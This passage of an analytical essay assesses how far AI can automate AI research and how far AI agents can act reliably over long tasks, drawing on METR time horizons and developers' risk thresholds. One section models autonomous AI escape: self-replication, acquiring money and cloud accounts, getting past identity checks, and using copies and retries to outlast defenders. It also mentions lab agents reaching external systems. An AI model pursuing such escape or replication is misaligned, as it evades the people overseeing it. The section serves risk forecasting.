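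The AI system described in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed the duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. This brute-force method resembles Anthropic's wide search for software flaws, except that no automatic check can confirm that a research idea is good.

To test whether the ideas worked, the Stanford team recruited 43 other researchers to carry out one randomly assigned idea each (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*). Nineteen of the ideas came from humans and 24 from the AI system, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their idea and could change details such as the choice of dataset, but not the core method. Each wrote a short paper, and 58 new reviewers scored the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows average scores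 out of 10.

| | Human ideas, before testing | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before testing | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. Poor execution doesn't explain the difference, because reviewers found that both groups followed their assigned ideas about equally faithfully and wrote code of equal quality. Nor does the stricter standard that reviewers apply once there are results to examine, because they applied it to the human ideas too, and three of those ideas' four scores hardly changed.

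The drop in scores makes the AI's ideas look worse than their final scores do. When each idea counts once, the human lead after testing is small enough to be chance. The lead becomes significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but several reviews of one project are not independent evidence. The ideas from an AI system built on a 2024 model looked much better at first, but they turned out about as well as those of the recruited researchers, or somewhat worse.

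The study also shows that even professional researchers have difficulty recognising a good idea before it is tested. Reviewers' scores before testing were mostly only weakly correlated with scores afterwards, and among the AI ideas, those that reviewers found more exciting tended to do worse.

### Running the experiments

AI has improved much more clearly at running experiments, though much of the evidence comes from the companies that sell it. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible without breaking the code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

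These multiples depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training, and recommends comparing the models with each other and with the human instead. But that comparison doesn't show how far the human would get if given a week.

Anthropic also reports a project in which its AI agents chose their own experiments. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions such as writing and running code, usually over many steps.) The agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% meant matching the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in around a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. Two people work about 80 hours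 in a normal week, so the agents had perhaps ten times as many working hours. Anthropic adds that the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models and that humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

### Two rejected papers

In that project, agents could try something, look at the score and try again. Most research has no such score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens without one. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data fed to a certain kind of model no longer resembles what it was built for. The agent worked on each question without access to the original paper.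 It had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and separate credits for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, except that the team had to fix one fault in the software around them. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote scripts that reproduced their results. But the graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

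Both graders said that the agents' opening hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The agents went wrong when those hypotheses failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tested six approaches in the first 14 hours, using small or artificial datasets, and ruled out all of them. It spent the roughly 110 hours left before its original deadline writing a paper that argued no such detector could exist, a conclusion its grader called "a huge leap".

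Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in different software. That agent ran out of money in just over two days, but its paper had many of the same weaknesses. It did find and use a real dataset, whereas the earlier agent had relied mostly on artificial ones.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred the approaches they had taken themselves. The team discloses that some of its core members, including Narayanan, the critic of Moravec's paradox, are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Blind review would have had problems too, since a developer can submit many papers and report only the ones a conference accepts. The team released its reviews and some of the agents' work for others to check. It is also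 hard to see how bias could lead graders to give a publishable paper a 1.

The agents may also have had too little time, since the original papers took months. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, because neither Opus agent used all its resources and the graders complained mainly about the choice of experiments. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

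### OpenAI's research intern

A month later, on 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern". It means a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. In October 2025, Sam Altman had set September 2026 as the deadline, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, so OpenAI made the forecast, did the work and decided whether it had succeeded.

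The intern needs a good deal of supervision. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. This figure leaves out failed tasks, where people may have intervened more, and counts a small correction the same as a rescue. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with an uncertain outcome.

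By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. As eWeek points out, this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A day that an agent spends on an unnecessary experiment still counts towards the total.

High-level planning made up very little of the text the agents produced. This may mean that they plan badly, but researchers may also prefer to do the planning themselves, and a plan is much shorter than the code it leads to. Clearer evidence comes from OpenAI, which reports that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

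### Proposing, choosing and judging

Researchers use "having ideas" to cover at least three skills: proposing something to try, choosing which proposal deserves the time and money, and judging whether the result is sound. AI is better at some of these than others.

AI can propose research ideas. Reviewers in 2024 rated its ideas as more novel than experts' ideas, and both of Kirgis and colleagues' graders found the agents' hypotheses reasonable. Anthropic reports that its employees and models now come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue.

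The agents went most obviously wrong in choosing what to pursue. They dropped ambitious ideas after weak tests and never started again. Anthropic has tried to measure this skill using 129 points in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each answer with what the human had done. It rated the answer from Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, as better 51% of the time, and the answer from Mythos Preview as better 64% of the time.

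But Anthropic had picked those points because the human chose badly. On another 127, where the human's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose a share f of a researcher's decisions are as weak as those in the first set and the rest are as strong as those in the second. The model would win overall in this proportion of cases:

0.64f + 0.20(1 − f)

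This reaches one half only if f is about 0.68, so on these figures the model would beat the researcher more than half the time only if more than about two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were poor. The two sets are extremes, and most decisions presumably fall between them, but the 64% alone makes the model look much better than it is. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative, because the test stayed the same.

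AI's ability to judge results is the hardest to assess. The agents in the two NeurIPS projects could send their drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never accepted one. It raised many of the same objections as the human graders, including that the agent's traits were "hand-picked" and that six failed measures did not prove that none could work. An AI could therefore identify the problems, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the reviewer also listed the most serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. Research cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that AI reviews focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty.

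The AI reviewer's rejection of two bad papers doesn't show good judgement, since a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected them. A simple check would be to give it the original authors' papers. If it can tell good research from bad, developers could use its verdicts to train agents to choose better, and Kirgis and colleagues think progress could then be quick.

This would also explain why Anthropic's agents did so well on the supervision problem. They proposed and chose their own experiments, but they immediately received a score showing how good each choice had been, while the agents writing conference papers had to judge that themselves.

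### Limits on computing power

Even perfect engineering would not speed up research by much if most of the time goes on something else. Suppose coding takes up a share c of a project's time and AI makes it s times as fast. The whole project then becomes faster by this factor:

1 / (1 − c + c/s)

If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes 100 times as fast, the whole project becomes only about twice as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. As Anthropic's models wrote more of its code, human review of that code became a bottleneck.

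Kokotajlo and Lifland expect more from automated coding. They guess that making coding about 100 times as fast would make research on algorithms about five times as fast, because companies would also use their chips better. A company could give its best team all its computing power for a while, run smaller experiments and catch bugs before they ruined a long run.

How much a shortage of chips would slow such a company is mostly guesswork. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of their computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for leading companies, whose research needs more computing. They used that figure to estimate that making every researcher 30 times as fast would speed up progress about sevenfold. Their estimate would have been roughly twice as high if they had kept the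 60% figure.

An episode at OpenAI suggests that there aren't enough chips for all the experiments researchers want to run. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's possible cyber abilities. The following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. OpenAI's researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments to run, which fits the view that ideas are easy to produce, though it doesn't show that the replacement experiments were any good.

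When chips are scarce, good taste in experiments is more valuable, because each poor experiment uses computing power that a better one could have used. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person instead of the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times faster, and Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute a factor of 3.25 of that to choosing experiments. According to Erdil, a skill in which the best people are this far ahead will look very hard, and AI has been slow to learn this one.

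### Does the order follow prestige?

So far, AI has mostly taken over the junior work in AI research before the senior work. It does much of the engineering, while people still decide what to work on. A forecaster who relied on this ordering would have been roughly right, which counts against the claim that a task's seniority among humans is a misleading guide to AI progress.

The forecasters' errors also count against the prestige explanation. Before running their experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 of their collaborators what they expected. Of the 11 who answered the question about engineering, nine predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they could not fix, but none of the agents did. The group gave a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and most of those who expected failure blamed a lack of creativity and judgement. They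 were therefore too pessimistic about engineering, the less prestigious skill, and roughly right about creativity and judgement. The best test for separating prestige from other causes would have one group forecast several skills at once. This survey comes close to that, but it involved only 12 people, who had low confidence in their answers.

Experts also underestimated AI coding in a larger survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which collected forecasts in November and December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than predicted. The section had only 15 problems at the time, so the forecast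 was off by only a few problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, two more than earlier models had solved between them. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by spring 2026 its panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact.

These coding forecasts don't directly cover research taste. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the institute on how AI might accelerate research, and found significant disagreement about what measurements of research ability imply.

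Kokotajlo and Lifland based their forecast on training data and ease of checking, but a forecast based on prestige would have put engineering and taste in the same order. To tell which is the better guide, we need skills for which the two forecasts differ. Making training code run many times faster is a job for skilled specialists, and AI now does it far faster than they can, presumably because every attempt can be timed. Proposing new ideas is also prestigious, and AI could do it passably in 2024. Both cases suggest that prestige is a poor guide and gave the right order for engineering and taste only by coincidence.

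But ease of checking doesn't explain everything either. Both of the rejected papers ran onto a tenth page, and NeurIPS, which allows nine, would have rejected them unread. The agents had been told the limit, and a simple program could have counted the pages.

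## Acting alone for long periods: reliability on ordinary steps

One of the threats that most worry safety researchers is an AI system running outside anyone's control. Most of what such a system would have to do is as ordinary as keeping to a page limit. It would have to keep itself running and, to spread, make working copies of itself. It would need money, an account with a company that rents out computers, and a way through that company's identity checks. It would also have to restart after crashes, pay the bill every month and keep track of what each copy was doing. People do similar chores every week without thinking of them as skills, so these tasks are easy to leave out of a threat model.

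To stay in operation, an agent has to get routine steps right for weeks, while a break-in has to work only once. Break-ins still attract more attention. In several incidents in 2026, AI laboratories' own agents reached external systems, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes the worry about autonomous agents that followed.

### Small error rates over many steps

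Suppose a plan has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p independently of the others, and a single failure ends the plan. The chance that the whole plan succeeds is:

p^n

A 100-step plan succeeds 37% of the time if each step has a 99% chance of success, and about 90% of the time if each step has a 99.9% chance. An employer might not notice the difference between an assistant who makes one mistake in 100 steps and one who makes one in 1,000. But the first has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake, while the second has a 37% chance.

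A plan with 100 ordinary steps that each work 99% of the time, and one brilliant step that works half the time, succeeds 18% of the time. Making the brilliant step certain to work raises that to 37%. Leaving it at 50% and making each ordinary step 99.9% reliable raises it to 45%. Threat modelers who look for the least likely step would pick the brilliant one, even though making the ordinary steps more reliable would improve the plan's chances more.

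The formula assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail and that mistakes are unrelated to each other. Neither assumption is quite true of real agents, and measurements of AI performance on increasingly long tasks show how inaccurate the formula is.

### A constant rate of failure

METR has AI agents attempt software tasks that it has also timed or estimated for skilled people. It then fits a curve of success against task length and reads off the 50% and 80% time horizons. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for the curve. On his model, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of work, where a minute means a minute of human working time. The 50% horizon, T, is then a half-life like that of a radioactive substance, and the chance of completing a task of length t is:

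0.5^(t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord thinks we should expect this if tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI system when Ord wrote, METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The model predicts 19 minutes for the 80% horizon, and the difference is well within the noise.

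Claude Opus 4.5 fits Ord's model much less well. In December 2025, METR put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, a record at the time, but its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, that 80% horizon was no better than those of older models. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes (0.322 × 289). It also implies that Opus 4.5 would fail about 6% of 27-minute tasks, but the failure rate on METR's curve is 20%.

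### Why the gap is wider

One possible reason is that agents fail most often near the start. An agent that misunderstands its instructions will usually go wrong early, and one that is still on track after the first hour has probably understood them. In February 2026, after seeing an analysis by Gus Hamilton, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that failure rates probably fall during a task. Hamilton had added a parameter, k, to the half-life formula, which becomes 0.5^((t/T)^k). The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls over time if k is below 1. For every AI model, k was below 1, typically about 0.6, and for people it was about 0.37.

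If its failure rate falls during a task, an agent does worse on short tasks than Ord's original model predicts, and better on long ones. The table shows the size of the difference when every curve has a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. METR's type of curve has its own slope parameter, which is about 0.58 given the 27-minute figure.

| Curve | 80% horizon | Chance of completing a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|
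| Constant failure rate | 93 minutes | 0.3% |
| Falling failure rate, k = 0.6 | 44 minutes | 8% |
| METR's type of curve | 27 minutes | 22% |

So the wide gap is a sign of unreliability on short tasks, but it may also mean that agents sometimes succeed at much longer ones. If the flatter curve is right, an agent that fails a fifth of its half-hour tasks could still complete a week's work about one time in five. But METR had hardly any tasks that long, so the last column is mostly extrapolation.

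Even with a k of 0.6, the 80% horizon would be longer than 27 minutes. Matching that figure would take a k of about 0.48. For this reason, Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to turn out more like a human, but Hamilton's estimate for it was close to those for other AI models. Ord says he is "pretty puzzled" and suspects noise.

The other main explanation is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for AI. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half the tasks and 40 hours on the other half. Its failure rate on each task is constant, as Ord first proposed. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is 2 hours 20 minutes and its 80% horizon is 22 minutes, about half of what a single half-life would predict. On tasks that take 2 hours 20 minutes, it completes 96% of the easier ones and 4% of the harder ones.

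According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. The outcome varied from run to run only on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore depends partly on which tasks METR chose, and an agent's 80% horizon can be short because it fails a few short tasks every time.

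Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows mathematically that a curve of success against length cannot separate the two explanations, because constant, falling and rising failure rates can all produce the same curve if tasks differ in the right way. Running the same task repeatedly helps to separate them. Requiring four successes out of four attempts should cut an agent's 50% horizon to a quarter if its failure rate is constant within each task, but should leave the horizon unchanged if the agent always succeeds or always fails on any given task. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon shrank by a factor of about 2.3, between these extremes.

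Zhao finds no evidence that failure rates fall within tasks. For the five best models on METR's original tasks, including Opus 4.5, the results suggest that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on. This depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, such as that repeated runs are independent. On the newer set of tasks, the result changes with how METR obtained the human times. Zhao also reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and drafting. The analysis is a good reason to doubt Hamilton's reading of the curve, but weak evidence for the opposite reading.

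Some of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may come from how they were measured. Until March 2026, METR mistakenly included an extra penalty term when fitting its curves (METR, 2026). That month, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes. The 80% horizon was now 36% of the 50% horizon, up from 25%, so the mistake had probably exaggerated the gap. The mistake can't explain the whole gap, because in Zhao's own fit to the same tasks, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 is still less than a quarter of its 50% horizon.

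The 80% horizon is also unstable at this length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. If a model succeeds on about 80% of tasks throughout that range, a slight improvement could move its 80% horizon from a few minutes to half an hour. The 50% horizon is uncertain too, with METR (2026) giving a 95% interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the original tasks. If the 50% horizon were 110 minutes, Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from the 27 that METR reported.

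Even 80% reliability is far too low for a threat that depends on long chains of routine steps. In the first calculation, 99% reliability per step gave a 37% chance of success over 100 steps. On Ord's original model, Opus 4.5 reaches 99% only on tasks of about four minutes. The 99% horizon is also poorly known. METR doesn't report one, because that would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. Ord notes that the two curves that best fit the data give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

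### Replication tests and office work

AISI, which underestimated AI's progress at hacking, also tests the skills an AI system would need to copy itself. The best models' success rate on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI cautions that the tests are simplified and run in controlled conditions, and that passing them doesn't show a model could copy itself in the real world.

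Success on separate skills is also weak evidence that a model can perform them all in a row. If copying took four stages and a model managed each one 60% of the time, it would get through all four 13% of the time. A model that always completed three stages and always failed the fourth would average 75% but never copy itself. Still, a rise from under 5% to over 60% is very fast. At the starting rate, the chance of completing all four stages would be less than 1 in 100,000.

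AI agents appear less reliable in real workplaces than METR's results suggest. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, by METR's measure, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. But OpenAI estimates that in October 2026, agents working unaided completed 46% of its own researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

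Part of the difference comes from how the two organisations count hours. METR times people who are new to the task, such as contractors, and they take longer than staff who know the project. OpenAI's figures are also its own estimates, and its researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve. But METR's tasks are easier in ways that matter for an AI acting alone. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of ways its tasks differ from real work: a computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and very few tasks punish mistakes. An AI system trying to support itself would have limited money and would face companies that want to shut it down.

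*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that forecasts based on METR's trend, and the original AI 2027 scenario, greatly overestimated the length of the tasks that AI can complete in real research. If so, they predicted capabilities too early, as one would expect if forecasters had overlooked ordinary obstacles. But the forecasters were extrapolating a measured trend, so they did not need to rank skills by prestige. They probably erred instead by assuming that performance on tidy tasks would carry over to untidy ones, which would also make forecasts too early.

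OpenAI's breakdown also doesn't clearly support the idea that dull steps are the hard part. Agents did best at monitoring training runs, a routine job, where they succeeded 79% of the time. They succeeded 35% of the time at launching the runs and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users, which takes more skill. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that they succeeded on 69% of communication tasks. So within OpenAI's work, the tasks people would expect to be harder were mostly harder for AI. Routine jobs are still a problem when they have to go right repeatedly, because at a 79% success rate, five in a row would all succeed only 31% of the time.

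### Retrying, recovering and copying

Agents can often notice a mistake and try again, which makes a long plan much more likely to succeed. Suppose an agent fails each step 1% of the time but always notices, and gets one more attempt with the same chance of failure. Each step then fails for good once in 10,000 times, and the 100-step plan succeeds 99% of the time, compared with 37% without retries. If the agent notices only half its failures, the plan succeeds 60% of the time.

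How often agents notice their mistakes therefore matters as much as how often they make them. TechRadar reports that work by OpenAI's agents can look finished and still need substantial correction, which suggests that they miss many errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites experiments in which early mistakes made later ones more likely, though the effect was much weaker when one model, Qwen3, reasoned before answering. It also warns that asking a model to reconsider can lead it to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. After some mistakes, such as sending money to the wrong place or getting an account closed, an agent can't try again.

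METR's time horizons already include recovery from errors, since a run counts as a success if the agent repairs its own mistakes along the way, so recovery can't be added on top of them. But the horizons do understate what agents can do, because they apply only to work that can't easily be split up. METR points out that solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems is not a 1,000-hour task. Much of the work of keeping a computer system running is similarly separable. Paying a bill in March has little to do with restarting a server in April, so an AI with a horizon of hours could perhaps keep itself going for months, provided it was very reliable on each short job.

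Running many copies can also make up for unreliability. By the same formula as in the search for software flaws, ten independent copies that each have a 37% chance of completing a plan have a 99% chance that at least one will succeed. The spread of an AI depends on how many working successors each copy leaves before it fails, much as the spread of an infection depends on how many people each patient infects. A copy that makes three attempts at replication, each with a 37% chance of success, leaves 1.1 successors on average. The population can grow if this average is above one, even though most attempts fail.

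This is probably the strongest argument against treating reliability as the bottleneck. But if defenders removed one copy in five before it made any attempts, the average would fall to 0.88 and the population would tend to die out. Each failed attempt also costs money and may alert someone.

As in the search for software flaws, running more copies of a model makes up for chance slips but not for tasks the model fails every time, so a thousand copies might all fail the same identity check. GPT-5's results suggest a mixture of chance slips and consistent failures. An AI might still find a way around a task it always fails, but tests that set one fixed task at a time give little evidence of how often it would.

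### How long unreliability might last

METR's estimates of the newest models are too rough to show how close they are to working alone for weeks. In 2026, METR warned on its public page that any time horizon above 16 hours was unreliable, because the models could already do most of its tasks. It estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The human times used for comparison are also uncertain, since METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

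In November 2026, METR published results from a new task set that includes much longer tasks. The title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, suggests that measurement is still difficult. Faisal, relaying a report in The Information, says the length of task that leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

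At that pace, unreliability would delay the threat more than prevent it. METR has found similar trends for its 50% and 80% horizons. If the ratio between them stayed as large as it was for Opus 4.5, models would complete 80% of tasks at a given length about a year after they first completed half of them. On Ord's original model, going from 50% to 99% would take 22 months. Ord estimated about four years because he assumed that horizons doubled every seven months. These delays would be longer if high reliability improved more slowly. The 50% and 80% horizons don't always rise together, as Opus 4.5 showed when it set a record at 50% without beating older models at 80%.

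METR's new tasks also tested judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI system acting alone for months would sometimes have to decide what to do when its plans no longer fitted the circumstances, and being able to pay bills reliably would not help it decide. These results give some support to forecasters who expected judgement to hold AI back for longer than chores.

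## Risk thresholds written in terms of human credentials

Anthropic describes the rules built on its capability thresholds as "if-then" commitments, which need a written description of the capability that triggers them. When the first such policies appeared in 2023, nobody had seen an AI that could do a researcher's job or help a beginner make a weapon, so the policies mostly defined their thresholds by describing humans.

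### The person in the definition

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (18 December 2023) graded weapons risk largely by who could get useful help from a model. At the Medium level, a model helps existing experts create a known threat. At High, it helps "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" do this, such as someone who has taken an introductory undergraduate biology course. At Critical, it helps anyone do this. A model could also reach High by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat.

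The 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has only two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, enabling them to create a known biological or chemical threat. Counterfactual means compared with the tools available in 2021, and a novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI dropped the level for people with no training. It also moved helping experts create a new threat up to Critical, which requires the threat to be highly dangerous. By August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

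Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective 8 July) sets one threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapon and another for new ones. A model reaches the first if it significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons. It reaches the second if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to new weapons. Anthropic has in mind a well-funded team that could use the model instead of recruiting one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there might be hundreds.

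Both companies also have levels for automating AI research. Until February 2026, one of Anthropic's was the ability to "fully automate entry-level AI research work", as Anthropic (2026) describes it. The table shows whether the person in each definition is the attacker or someone whose work the model can match.

| Policy | Level | Person in the definition | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | High, weapons | someone with basic training | attacker |
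| OpenAI, April 2025 | High, biological and chemical | novice with a basic technical background | attacker |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known weapons | someone with, say, a science degree | attacker |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | New weapons | world-leading specialist | match for the model |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI research | entry-level researcher | match for the model |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High, self-improvement | mid-career research engineer | match for the model |

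Intuitions about human difficulty are a bigger problem when a risk threshold uses a person as the standard the model must match than when it describes someone the model might help. To judge how far an AI is from replacing a world-leading specialist, most people will think about how long a human takes to become one. If the threshold names a novice attacker, they have to judge how much help a beginner needs instead.

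Anthropic changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold, which covers new weapons, in May 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the change, notes that the earlier wording referred to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The change could matter in practice, although Anthropic calls it a clarification. A model that made such a team much faster without replacing its leading specialist would seem to meet the old definition but not the new one.

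Google DeepMind relies less on qualifications. In its framework of 17 April 2026, the company starts from the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and sets each critical level at the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. The September 2025 version described the attackers in its weapons level as having low to medium resources and did not mention their education. Its most demanding AI research level was the ability to automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

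### Three meanings of "PhD-level"

None of these definitions mentions a doctorate, but companies and journalists often describe strong models as "PhD-level". The label can mean that a model passes exams that people with doctorates find hard, that it can do their jobs, or that it makes a novice as capable as someone with a doctorate.

The usual exam is GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who had doctorates in the subject or were studying for one. Other experts in the same subject got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they spent more than half an hour on a typical question and could search the web. Guessing would get 25%. Rein and colleagues wanted hard questions for experiments on how people could supervise an AI that knows more than they do, and weren't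 trying to define a level of ability.

The people who scored 34% on GPQA were also experts, but in other subjects. A physicist with a doctorate is therefore not "PhD-level" on its biology questions, and a model that does well in biology, physics and chemistry has a range that hardly any human has.

Leading models have scored above 90% on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, since late 2025. With so few questions, a score of 92% has a margin of error of nearly four percentage points, so the test can hardly show which of two leading models knows more science. It also does not measure whether either model could help someone make a weapon.

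OpenAI's o3 shows how much the three meanings can differ. When it came out in April 2025, it scored about 83% on the Diamond questions and beat 94% of the virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test. It was much less able to do a scientist's job. It could not do laboratory work, and METR estimated its 50% time horizon on software tasks at under two hours, while a research project can take months.

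Novices using o3 and similar models outscored experts on written virology questions but gained no clear advantage in the Active Site laboratory trial. OpenAI apparently did not think o3 had reached High, its novice threshold. In June 2025, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach it, according to Fortune (2025).

### How an exam replaces the person

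The most direct way to test a novice threshold would be to see whether novices can make a weapon with AI. No responsible developer would do that, and even the Active Site trial, which used harmless substitutes, was slow and expensive. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the risk itself is also difficult to estimate reliably. It notes that developers have converged on help for non-experts as their threshold in biology.

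Evaluators therefore turn to tests of the model alone, many of which are exams. For people, an exam is decent evidence that someone can do the job, because the years of training that teach a virologist the answers also teach them to work in a laboratory. A language model can learn the answers from text without doing the work. An evaluator who treats its score as a human qualification infers competence from performance, which Brooks warned about.

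This substitution appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. The framework defines Tier 2 for weapons in the same terms as OpenAI's High level, as enabling novices to create known threats. But its example of Tier 2 is a model that gives detailed information "similar to direct interactions with subject matter experts" and enables successful troubleshooting. A model could come close to this description by answering questions well, even if the novices who use it still fail in the laboratory.

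Using an exam score as the threshold can trigger an alarm long before a model is dangerous. A developer who had assumed that a model able to outscore the median virologist could also give novices dangerous help would have raised the alarm in February 2024, about a year and a half before the Active Site trial.

Exams are more useful for ruling out danger than for confirming it. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its tests can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't prove it has. Once models pass every exam, the exams can no longer rule out danger, and a developer has to find a harder test, measure something closer to the real task, or rely on judgement. OpenAI also uses other evidence, including attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour and expensive evaluations by outside groups.

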